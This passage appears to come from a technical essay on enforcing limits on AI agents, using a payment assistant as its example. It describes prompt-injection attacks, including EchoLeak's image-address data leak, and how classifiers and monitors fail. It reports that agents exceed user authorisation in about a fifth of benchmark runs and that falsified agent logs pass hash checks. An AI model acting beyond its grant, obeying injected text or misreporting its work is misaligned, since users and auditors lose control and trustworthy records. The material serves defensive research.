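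Reddy and colleagues added four short checks that ran before any change to the database and did not call a language model. One blocked cancellations that were not allowed because of the fare, timing, insurance or segments already flown. The others covered baggage, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent had not read. When a check blocked a request, it returned a reason, and the agent could try something else.

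The agent attempted each of 50 tasks five times with and without the gates. For the cheaper model, Reddy and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 15 new attempts per task:

| Runs | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, first experiment | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeat | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The improvement for GPT-4o mini is unlikely to be chance, since it was almost identical in the repeat. In the first experiment, the gain was concentrated in the 26 tasks in which a gate refused something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The small rise on the other tasks could easily be noise. The share of tasks that succeeded on all five attempts also rose, from 8% to 26%. The evidence for GPT-5.2, a stronger model, is weaker because nobody repeated that experiment and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from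 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

Blocking a forbidden cancellation can make a task succeed because it leaves the booking intact. In one task, the customer gave false information to get a cancellation that the policy didn't allow. The gate checked the booking record, so the false information didn't affect its decision. Agents with the gate handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts, while each version without it succeeded at most once in 16.

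The four gates varied widely in accuracy. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the benchmark's reference solution. All 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were correct, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 refusals blocked changes that the reference solution makes. In Ray's terms, the baggage gate badly lacked transparency. It applied its rule consistently, but the rule in its code evidently differed from the airline's.

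Such errors may be common if language models write the rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Maya therefore has good reason to read the fields of her grant before she signs it.

The airline gates were also unsound when their own code crashed. The system then let the request through, so that programming errors would not block legitimate work. That may be acceptable in an experiment, but a payment gate should refuse the request when it fails. Otherwise, Maya's cap would no longer be a guarantee, because anyone who found an input that crashed the gate could get past it.

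The gates were of little use where the tools already checked the rules. In a set of retail tasks with such tools, the number of successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37, largely because a faulty gate blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. The airline result comes from a single set of tasks, and Reddy and colleagues did not test whether clearer instructions to the model would have worked as well.

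A refusal doesn't ensure that the agent finds a permitted way to finish. In one airline task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, the agents often found another unsafe route. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding rests on one study and needs independent replication.

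## Rules that depend on meaning, source or purpose

Maya might also want the assistant to send no private data to strangers, to ignore instructions hidden in suppliers' emails, and to use her calendar only for arranging meetings. The gate can't check these rules by comparing an amount with a limit. Whether an email contains private data depends on what the text means, and whether the assistant should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it. Whether the assistant used her calendar only for arranging meetings depends partly on what it would have done if the calendar had been different.

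### Missed violations and false refusals

Ray's results on exact rules don't apply when the gate has to rely on a classifier, for instance to decide whether an email contains private data. The classifier gives the email a score between 0 and 1, and the gate refuses the email if the score is at or above a threshold θ. The gate misses a violation if an email with private data scores below θ, and it makes a false refusal if a harmless email scores θ or more. Lowering θ reduces misses but increases false refusals.

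Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to describe the best possible trade-off between misses and false refusals. For every miss rate β, roc(β) is the lowest rate of false refusals that any rule using the same information can achieve. An operator therefore can't beat this limit by adding software that works from the same score. The gate would need more information, such as the earlier conversation or Maya's address book. Extra information is guaranteed to do no harm only if the gate makes the best possible use of it, and a language model may judge less accurately when given a longer text.

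Small miss rates also add up. If the gate misses 1% of violations and a run contains 50 independent ones, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. If only one in ten of the 50 emails is a violation, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%.

### Certifying a miss rate

An operator could measure the miss rate on old examples, but a good result might be luck. Ray applies a method called conformal risk control, which chooses the threshold so that the miss rate comes with a guarantee:

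1. Collect n real violations and let the classifier score each one.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a target miss rate τ, calculate k = (n + 1)τ, rounded down, and set θ to the k-th lowest score.
4. If k is 0, refuse everything.

Suppose the operator has 99 violations and wants a miss rate of 1%. Then k is 1, so θ is the lowest of the 99 scores, and the gate misses a new violation only if its score is lower than all of them. If the new violation is typical of the others, each of the 100 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance of a miss is at most 1 in 100. With only 98 violations, k rounds down to 0, and the gate has to refuse every email.

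That guarantee covers one step. To keep the chance of any miss in a 50-step run below 1%, the operator would have to divide that target by 50, which raises the minimum to 4,999 labelled violations. Ray also gives a version that avoids the division by treating each whole run as one example, but it requires recorded runs that are typical of future runs from beginning to end.

"Typical" here means that the labelled violations and the future ones are exchangeable, so their order carries no information, as with cards from one shuffled deck. This assumption fails if the operator calibrated the gate on leaked addresses and the assistant begins to leak medical letters. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of examples and future runs, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses more than 1% of violations. The guarantee doesn't limit false refusals.

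Exchangeability is least plausible when someone is trying to get past the classifier. Ray proves that if an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η at each step, the chance of a miss in a run of H steps is at most δ + Hη, where δ is the original target for the run. With a target of 1%, 50 steps and an η of two percentage points, this bound is 101%, so it guarantees nothing. In one of Ray's tests, changing the text that the classifiers read raised the miss rates of eight of the 11 classifiers by 20 to 60 percentage points. Maya's daily cap doesn't have this weakness, because the gate enforces it without a classifier.

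### Twenty-three classifiers

Ray tested 23 models as classifiers on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Hempel and colleagues used for KAIROS. Ordinary user requests made up 97 of the instructions, and the other 35 were attackers' goals, which counted as violations. The models saw only the instructions, without any conversation. The probability that a model scored a random violation higher than a random ordinary request ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Larger models were not consistently better.

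Ray then repeatedly set each model's threshold on half of the examples and tested it on the other half. For a target miss rate of 5%, every model had to refuse everything, because the rule needs at least 19 violations to set a usable threshold and half of the 35 violations is at most 18. With a target of 10%, Google's Gemma 2 9B missed 1.0% of violations but refused 78% of ordinary requests. With a target of 20%, it missed 13.8%, but there were so few examples that the true rate could have been as high as 26.4%.

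The share of harmless calls refused was much lower on another of Ray's test sets, which contained 60 labelled tool calls. A model with 7 billion parameters and a target of 10% refused only 3% of harmless calls and missed 6.4% of violations. An operator would therefore have to measure the refusal rate on emails like Maya's. Holding doubtful emails for her approval is less drastic than refusing them, but at Gemma's rate she would be asked about almost four in five harmless emails and might soon stop reading the questions.

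### Refusals that change what the agent does next

These measurements treat the assistant's proposals as fixed, but an assistant whose email the gate refuses will often try something else. Ray proves that this can make the measurements misleading. Two assistants can behave identically until the gate refuses a proposal, and their proposals can get identical scores from the classifier. After a refusal, one proposes something harmless, while the other may propose a new violation. The second needs more refusals to stay safe, but no test without a gate can distinguish the two.

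Ray also found this effect in practice. He tested an agent on 389 pairs of a task and an attack, with and without a gate. A strict gate stopped 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when the gate was on, because a refusal had led the agent to take different actions. A more lenient gate stopped 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was on, a difference that could easily be chance.

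In a larger experiment with 949 runs per condition, the strict gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4. It did so by refusing 78% of all tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. On the experiment's office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the gate reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. An operator therefore has to test the assistant with the gate on, and again after changing the threshold.

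### Keeping strangers' text away from the choice of action

Sometimes the proposed action contains no sign of a violation. Ray made 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted text that a tool had returned. A classifier that sees only the call can do no better than guess. When Ray included the instruction's source, a 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs, but a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the rest.

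Ordinary software can track sources without relying on a model to notice them. In information-flow control, the software labels each value with its source, and anything it computes from an untrusted value is also labeled untrusted. The strictest guarantee would be that untrusted text cannot change the assistant's effects. Maya could not use such an assistant, because hers has to pay the amounts stated on invoices that suppliers write. A more practical guarantee is that untrusted text can supply details for an action but cannot determine which action the assistant takes.

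CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) aims to do this. In designs of this kind, the agent fixes its plan from the user's request before it reads anything untrusted (Dongol, 2026, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*). Maya's plan might be to find the stationer's latest invoice, read the amount and account number, and propose one payment. A request in the invoice for a copy of her contacts cannot add a step to this plan. CaMeL also tracks data through the plan and attaches capabilities, which restrict what the software may do with each value.

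A related arrangement uses two language models. One reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so it can only answer questions such as "What is the amount?" A hidden instruction can still make that model give a false answer. A fixed plan also does not protect Maya from the altered invoice, because the plan takes the account number from the supplier's text.

### The agent that never obeys a stranger

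Dongol defines exactly how much influence a stranger's text may have by comparing the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor (his term for the gate), but its model reads untrusted text as data and never follows instructions in it. The real agent has relative integrity if strangers can make it do only what they could also make the reference agent do.

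More precisely, let TE(τ) be the list of trusted inputs and effects in a run τ, in the order they occur. Suppose another run has the same trusted inputs as τ but a different list. Something other than the trusted inputs, normally a stranger's text, must have made the difference. The definition then requires a run τ̂ of the reference with

TE(τ̂) = TE(τ)

The untrusted text in τ̂ may differ from the text in τ. Dongol illustrates this with an agent whose task is to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The reference makes one payment, to the payee and for the amount in the invoice. The real agent obeys whatever the invoice tells it to do:

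| What the invoice asks for | Could the reference do the same? | Relative integrity |
|---|---|---|
| an ordinary payment | yes | holds |
| a change of payee to Mallory | yes, from an invoice that names Mallory as payee | holds |
| an extra £1,000 for Mallory | no, because it pays only once | fails |
| deletion of Bob's email after the payment | no, because it never deletes anything | fails |

The change of payee passes because it gives the attacker nothing new. He could have put Mallory's details in the payee field and got the same payment from an agent that ignores instructions in the invoice. The plan needs correcting because it relies on the invoice to identify the payee.

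Relative integrity does not cover leaks. In an attack called EchoLeak, an email led Microsoft 365 Copilot to put the user's data in the web address of an image, and fetching the image sent the data to the attacker. Relative integrity still holds, because the reference could have fetched the same image if an honest email had already contained that address. Dongol therefore also uses relative security, under which every leak through the agent must be a leak through the reference too. EchoLeak violates relative security because, for a given email, the image address the real agent fetches varies with the user's data, while the reference always fetches the same image.

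An agent can pass the integrity and security tests and still be unsafe. Dongol describes a support desk where a language model decides whether an email contains the customer's secret credential. An attacker writes that the desk has already verified him, and the model accepts this claim. An honest customer with the right credential would get the same reply, so integrity holds. The reference also reveals whether a guessed credential is right, so security holds. But the attacker's email works for every customer, and no single email could do that with the reference. The desk therefore fails Dongol's third property, relative robustness, which requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the effects. He repairs the desk by having ordinary code compare the credentials.

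The same paper proves that one defence gives all three properties. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor revokes every tool that a hidden instruction could call. Those tools stay revoked unless the model starts a fresh session, even if later input is trusted. The result holds for every plan in the paper's basic planning language and for every choice the model might make about which instructions to obey. Revoking the tools later is not enough, because an instruction can take effect before then.

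This defence would be too strict for Maya, because an assistant that had read an invoice could no longer pay it. A list of her suppliers' accounts would be more practical. In Dongol's banking example, such a list blocks injected payments to unlisted accounts, but an attacker can still cause a second payment to a listed supplier. Maya's daily cap would at least limit the amount.

The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked Dongol's theorems, but the theorems concern simplified models of agents and assume that the plan and the monitor are correct. An agent that always pays both Bob and Mallory, whatever the invoice says, has relative integrity because no stranger caused the extra payment. The guarantee likewise does not cover a language model's mistakes in writing the plan.

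### Why one run cannot show a misuse of purpose

Maya might let the assistant use her calendar to arrange a meeting, and share when she is free but not why she is busy. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to explain rules about purpose. The user has the same free slots in two runs, but the assistant offers slot 10 when a busy slot contains an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it contains a confidential job interview.

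Both offers are reasonable, since the user is free in both slots. But the runs differ only in the reason she is busy, so the assistant's choice depended on that reason, which it had no permission to use for this purpose. A person who knew the assistant's habits could learn about the interview from the offer.

Like the earlier rule that Maya's emails must reveal nothing about her bank balance, this rule has to compare runs. Write D(t) for the private information that the purpose allows the assistant to use in run t, such as free and busy times. Write α(t) for the parts of its disclosure that matter to the policy, such as which slots it offered. For any two runs t and t′ with the same task, the rule is

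D(t) = D(t′) ⇒ α(t) = α(t′)

Someone has to choose D and α for each purpose, which can take a lot of judgment. A bad choice changes which disclosures count as violations.

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this rule. A run is always consistent with itself, so an assistant that only ever produced that one run would comply. An alarm about the run would be false for that assistant, so the monitor can never raise one. Giving the monitor a better model or a more detailed view of the run does not change this result.

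A second theorem makes this result more convincing. The first may seem to depend on its definition of a false alarm, which includes alarms raised when the assistant is leaking. The second concerns assistants that make random choices, and monitors that see the task, the permitted information and the disclosure, but not the hidden reasons. Anything such a monitor can see in one run could have come from an assistant that ignores the hidden reasons or from another that leaks them, so whatever the monitor decides will be wrong for one of them. The auditor with an unsigned grant had the same problem, because two different histories had left identical evidence.

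Pandey and colleagues see three ways to detect violations:

- Accept false alarms, for instance by blocking every message after the assistant has read the reasons in the calendar.
- Audit the assistant offline, by running it many times with the same free slots but different reasons.
- Compare runs while the assistant is in use.

Comparison gives conclusive evidence only when the rule forbids any difference. A randomised assistant might offer different slots by chance, so an auditor needs many samples and can still only estimate whether the hidden reason affects which slots are offered.

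It is better to prevent the problem by hiding the reasons from the assistant. If the mediator gives the model only Maya's free and busy times when the model writes the offer, the offer can't depend on why she is busy. This may require an extra run of the model, and the assistant can't use the hidden details for legitimate purposes, such as keeping the hour after a difficult interview free.

### Models that judge one run or two

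Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as monitors on ten versions of the scheduling example, three times each. When the models were shown one action at a time, eight never blocked a leaking run, and the ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of 30 trials. When they were shown both runs together, eight of the nine detected the violation in all 30 trials. Llama 4 Maverick detected it in only 17, so access to both runs is necessary but doesn't guarantee that a model will detect the difference. All nine always blocked an obvious violation that forwarded data to an outsider, so they probably weren't simply permissive.

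The paper also assesses which of eight kinds of violation six existing defences could detect, based on their published designs and without running them. It judges that CaMeL could detect five, and that two other information-flow systems, Fides and SAFEFLOW, could detect seven each. None of the six compares runs, so none detects this misuse of purpose without false alarms.

A model may behave well without a monitor. In 80 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not leak the reason for a busy slot, so the true rate is below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. An early analysis found a statistically significant leak only because its software counted a particular word. The slots offered were the same in both conditions.

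Some violations can't be detected from any single action but can be detected within one run. In another of the paper's experiments, the model Qwen3-30B made disclosures that were each permitted but together exceeded the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that checked each action against the purpose, there were still 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total of what the agent had disclosed prevented all of them and blocked none of the harmless control runs. A limit on total disclosure is the same kind of rule as Maya's daily cap, so the gate can enforce it exactly.

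### Agents that have only the user's words to go by

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether a good model respects the user's instructions without a mediating system. It contains 286 tasks, built from 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than its user authorised. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The software lets the agent post there, but the user hasn't authorised it to do so.

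The test software never blocked the unauthorised action and always left a permitted way to finish the task. Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs. The agents went beyond their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for one setting of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one setting of GLM 5.3.

Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of completed runs, so finishing the task did not show that an agent had behaved well. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, as the rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to unauthorised actions more often than malicious instructions did (23.5% against 17.6%). A defence against strangers' instructions would therefore leave much of this problem unsolved.

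Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. The difference remained after adjustment for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and subject area. But the agents chose when to ask, so the experiment doesn't prove that asking caused the improvement. The simulated user also answered every question and never approved an unauthorised action, whereas Maya might miss a question or approve such an action on a busy day.

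Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around known failures, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. The true rate on these tasks could be higher, since the benchmark counts only unauthorised actions its designers listed in advance. A language model judged the runs, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on authority in 97.

### What a mediator can promise about intent

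In the forum task, a mediator could have prevented the post without working out what the user meant. If the signed grant gives the agent read-only access to the forum, the gate refuses the post whether the agent misunderstood the request, followed a stranger's instruction or thought that posting would help.

But "consult the forum" could also mean asking a question there. If the grant includes posting and Maya signs it without noticing that, the gate will let the post through. The mediator can guarantee that the assistant's effects conform to the grant she signed, but not that they match what she had in mind, because the grant is the only statement of her wishes that the gate can check.

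## Keeping a record that others can check

If the assistant makes a payment in January and Maya disputes it in March, her accountant has to work from a record kept by the operator, which may owe Maya a refund. The accountant needs to know that the record was accurate when it was made and that nobody has changed it since. Cryptographers have good ways to show that a record hasn't changed, but confirming that it was accurate requires an account from someone other than the operator.

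### A hash tree over eight entries

Suppose the mediator writes these entries in one day:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Maya's signed grant |
| 2 | order to pay the stationer £120 |
| 3 | order to pay the stationer £180 |
| 4 | refusal of £240 to the stationer |
| 5 | Maya's signed approval of £450 |
| 6 | order to pay £450 |
| 7 | the bank's confirmation of the three payments |
| 8 | Maya's signed revocation of the grant |

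The mediator hashes each entry to get h1 to h8. It then hashes these in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root:

```
                   root
              /            \
         h1234              h5678
        /     \            /     \
     h12       h34      h56       h78
    /   \     /   \    /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4  h5   h6   h7   h8
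```

If someone later changes £180 to £80 in entry 3, h3, h34, h1234 and the root all change. The mediator signs the root and sends it to Maya's phone, which only has to store 32 bytes and a signature.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry belongs to the tree with a given root. To prove that entry 3 is in the record, the operator gives the accountant the entry and three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678. The accountant then does the following:

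1. Hash the entry to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Hash h1234 with h5678, and compare the result with the root on Maya's phone.

Three hashes of 32 bytes make a proof of 96 bytes, and the accountant doesn't have to read the other seven entries.

A consistency proof shows that a longer record still contains an earlier one unchanged. Suppose Maya's phone also saved the root after entry 6. The operator sends h1234, h56 and h78, another 96 bytes, and the phone checks two equations, where H is the hash function:

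old root = H(h1234, h56)

new root = H(h1234, H(h56, h78))

The same h1234 and h56 appear in both equations. If the operator had altered any of the first six entries in between, it would need two different inputs with the same hash to satisfy both.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. At 10,000 entries, the proof needs at most 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. In a plain hash chain, each hash covers one entry and the hash before it. To link the first of 10,000 entries to the latest hash, the operator would have to send at least the hashes of all 9,999 later entries, or about 320 kilobytes.

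### Logs whose keepers nobody has to trust

This use of hash trees comes from research on logs kept by an untrusted party. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* considers a logger that stores events for many clients. Auditors repeatedly challenge the logger to prove that individual events are still present and that the current log is consistent with what they saw before. Commercial products of the time used write-only hardware, which customers had to trust, and earlier cryptographic methods were too slow. In tests, Crosby and Wallach's tree handled more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits a second. They assumed that the logger might become dishonest at an unknown time, and their design protects the events logged before then.

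Certificate Transparency applies the same idea to the certificates that identify websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, sets out the current rules and defines the tree above with one addition. The log puts a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

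When someone submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate within a fixed time. If the log later can't produce an inclusion proof, the signed timestamp is evidence against it. Maya's mediator could similarly return a signed receipt for her revocation. Her phone would keep the receipt, so the operator could not later claim that the message never arrived.

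Website owners have to search the logs for certificates they never ordered, because the logs don't prevent or detect bad certificates on their own. Likewise, even a perfect hash tree doesn't help Maya unless she or someone else checks a proof.

### Two histories from one operator

An operator can keep two trees and show different histories to different people, which is called equivocation. Suppose it makes a £150 payment just after Maya revokes the grant, and wants to hide the violation. It shows Maya a record in which entry 8 is her revocation and no payment follows. It shows the bank a record in which entry 8 is the £150 order and entry 9 is the revocation, so that the payment appears to have come first. The two records share their first seven entries. The operator can give each party valid inclusion proofs, and also valid consistency proofs as long as it keeps extending both trees.

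If the operator shows Maya and the bank conflicting records, they can detect it by comparing roots. If both records have eight entries, the operator's signatures on two different roots prove that it showed them different records. If one record is longer, they can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator can't produce.

Certificate Transparency has the same weakness. Laurie and colleagues say that users must treat each log as a trusted third party, because a log could show them inconsistent views. Clients could compare the roots they have received, a technique called gossip, but the 2021 rules describe this as an active area of research and don't define it. Gossip should be easier for Maya, whose record concerns only a few parties. Each statement from her bank could include the latest root the bank has seen.

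The operator could also publish its roots where everyone sees the same list. A timestamp from an outside service isn't enough, because the operator could get timestamps for two different roots and show each party a different one.

Publication also has to be frequent, because the operator can still rewrite anything it has added since the last published root.

### False entries under a valid seal

A hash tree protects whatever the mediator writes, including a false entry. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by modifying aider, a coding assistant, to falsify its record during the run while sealing that record with a hash chain. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, claiming that every test had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

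The preprint is named after the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct don't prove what it did. It examines the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and in the other three the framework's own software wrote the log. The sixteen did not include PunkGo, which keeps its log in a hash tree.

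Language models did this audit and had to cite a file and line for each judgment. A model from another company also found no such record in any of the sixteen tools and agreed on 15 of the detailed ratings. People checked some of the audit's other ratings but none on this question. The sample consists of coding tools with public source code, so it provides little evidence about commercial assistants that pay invoices.

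Records can also have unintended gaps. SWE-agent, one of the sixteen, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends more than one in a reply, the software rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved records lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, and 19 of the runs had at least one missing. Among 365 unaltered records from five frameworks, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

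These omissions could matter in a dispute. If the model had sent three requests to pay the same invoice, Maya's accountant would want to know, even if the mediator had carried out only one.

### What careful readers miss

A skilled reader might still notice that something is wrong. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran five of the frameworks on fourteen programming tasks and gave the records to three language models. Each reader also received the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code. The models had to name the fault that the agent had worked on. They also had to say whether someone had altered the record, after seeing 115 originals and 115 copies with one entry removed, changed or added. Groups of people did similar tasks, with majority votes deciding their answers:

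| Reader | Named the fault | Recognised an altered record | Wrongly called an original altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| People | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Claude was the most useful reader overall, though it missed about half of the alterations. The researchers made the alterations hard to spot by revising their method until a strong model could not reliably tell which copy in a pair had been altered, so clumsier changes would be easier to find.

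The 91% warrants some caution because it depends on a majority of three grading models, and the strictest alone would have given 72%. Claude Sonnet 5 also both drove the agents and named the faults in these runs. When models from two other companies drove the agents, it still named the fault in 83% and 88% of runs.

Missing entries were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude objected to 7 of the 14 records that lacked a reply, but also to 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek objected to 8 of the 14 records that lacked a reply and to 11 of 14 faithful ones.

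The models also overstated the strength of their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and report whether anything other than the agent's own words supported it. A mechanical rule then traced who had written each passage. The share of quotations for which the models reported such support was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share found by the rule. An auditor who asks a language model how well supported its findings are may therefore get an answer that is much too confident.

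### Comparing two accounts of one run

Reading the mediator's log more carefully can't recover a message the mediator never recorded, but a separate recorder can keep its own copy. Dai and colleagues built a recorder that sits at two points the mediator has to go through. It stores every request and reply that passes between the mediator and the language model. It also sits between the mediator and the computer, where it stores every program started and every file changed. The mediator can't write to this record, which the paper calls a ledger.

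After the run, software compares the ledger with the mediator's record in both directions:

- Anything in the ledger but not in the record is an omission.
- Anything in the record but not in the ledger is a fabrication or a changed entry.

The comparison needs a short rule for each record format to split the file into entries. It also needs exemptions for text that the mediator legitimately writes itself, such as an error message. The comparison found all 28 of the falsehoods that aider's hash chain had failed to reveal. Three harder tests used records that the rules' authors had not seen when they wrote the main rules:

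| Test | Alterations found | Originals wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five formats, some exemptions added afterwards | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three formats with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more formats under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The first row understates how common false alarms would have been in practice. With only the exemptions the researchers named in advance, the comparison flagged 37 of the 115 originals. Most of these flags concerned a run's final tool output, which the mediator never sends back to the model. The second row is better evidence because nobody could adjust the rules after seeing the records. The comparison also reported missing entries in 15 of that row's 84 originals, but these were real gaps left by tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

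Software that never flagged anything would also produce no false alarms. The researchers therefore compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different run, and the software flagged every one.

In another test, a language model was given the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked to add a false entry to the record without being detected. The software caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence, because it checked only whether the text occurred in the ledger, not how often. A stricter version, which lets each ledger entry support only one record entry, caught all 50 attempts in a second round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 originals in one format.

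Maya's recording guarantee requires a separate entry for each payment, so her second writer would need the stricter version.

The overhead seems modest. The ledger's connection to the model added about one millisecond per call. The necessary data took up 1.08 times as much space as the records themselves, although the prototype used 2.78 times as much because it kept many intermediate copies. All of these results come from the system's own developers, who tested it on programming tasks that lasted at most seven minutes.

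### Who keeps the second account

If Maya's operator also runs the second writer, it can alter both accounts so that they match. Dai and colleagues assume that the party running the ledger is honest. The ledger's database blocks changes and deletions, but its owner can switch that protection off.

The company that supplies the language model may have a copy of each call that the operator can't change. For the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers retrieved the model company's copies of all 708 calls, and each matched the ledger exactly. But in later runs with two other frameworks, the company returned only 192 of 268 copies for one and 234 of 316 for the other. The researchers looked up each copy by its identifier. An auditor who got the identifiers from the operator would miss any call the operator had left out, so the model company would also have to supply the list of identifiers.

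The model company's record is independent only if the company isn't also the operator. In the Medicare case OpenAI was both, so its stored copies would not have given Services Australia a second account of what happened.

| Second writer | What it can confirm | What it can't confirm | When it stops being independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger on the operator's computers | calls to the model, programs run, files changed | what remote services did | the operator controls it |
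| Model company | text sent to and from the model | whether the mediator acted on the text | it is also the operator |
| Bank | payment orders received and money moved | why the assistant proposed a payment | it colludes with the operator or is at fault itself |
| Maya's phone | grants, approvals and revocations she signed | anything the assistant did | someone else controls the phone or its key |

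No row covers everything, so Maya benefits from having several. The operator would need the bank's help or a forged approval from Maya's phone to hide an unauthorised payment from an auditor who sees all four accounts. But if every party with a copy colluded on the same false story, comparing the copies would not expose it.

Maya's own copy fills a gap in the ledger. The ledger can show that the mediator sent the model a sentence, but not who first wrote it, so the comparison leaves out prompts that the mediator writes. An operator could therefore insert "Maya wants you to pay this stranger £300" and attribute it to her. Her signature on each grant distinguishes her instructions from invented ones.

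### Payments and other remote effects

The mediator can also give the model and the auditor the same false information. In a further experiment, Dai and colleagues changed the output of a failing program test to a pass before it reached either the model or the record, so the half of the ledger that stores model traffic also contained the false result. The other half had stored the program's exit code, a number that showed the test had failed. This exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

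A bank payment doesn't produce an exit code on the operator's computer to show whether it succeeded. Suppose the mediator tells the model that a £180 payment succeeded when the bank rejected it. The record and the model traffic will both contain the false confirmation. A local ledger might not reveal this, because the connection to the bank is encrypted. It would also omit a payment that the operator made from another computer with the same credential. *Hearsay* doesn't test effects on remote services, because its agents worked on local files and, in the strictest runs, had no network connection except to the model.

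The second account of a remote effect therefore has to come from the remote service. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about bills for language model use, shows how an auditor can use such accounts. In its setting, a broker passes an agent's calls to a model company and bills the user. The broker could bill one genuine receipt twice and omit another. Every receipt on the bill would still be genuine, and the total would be correct if the two calls cost the same.

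Their protocol requires both the broker and the model company to sign each call as it passes between them. Either party can then give its copy directly to the auditor. The auditor counts the receipts N(c) on the bill for each call identifier c and requires

N(c) = 1 if there is a signed acceptance of c, and N(c) = 0 otherwise

The same check would work for Maya's payments. Suppose the bank accepted orders 71 and 72, each for £120 to the stationer, but the record lists order 71 twice. The total is correct, but N(71) is 2 and N(72) is 0, so the record fails the check.

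Du and colleagues prove that the audit is sound relative to the evidence the auditor receives. If both parties hide a call, the auditor has no signed acceptance to count. In their tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 attacks that used validly signed evidence, and the protocol added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request.

Banks have good reasons to keep such evidence, but many other services don't. If the assistant fills in a form on a supplier's website, the supplier may keep no record, or only one that it can edit. The operator could route such effects through a proxy run by another company, which would at least keep a copy of what the assistant sent. Otherwise the recording guarantee for these effects depends on the mediator alone.

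### Erasing the text but keeping the proof

A complete record of what Maya's assistant did would include her mail, her suppliers' bank details and whatever strangers had written to her. She, her suppliers or the strangers may want some of it erased. But deleting an entry from a hash tree would make it impossible to reproduce the root.

The mediator can avoid this by keeping the text outside the tree. For each entry, it draws a long random number, called a salt, and puts only this value in the tree:

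C = H(salt, text)

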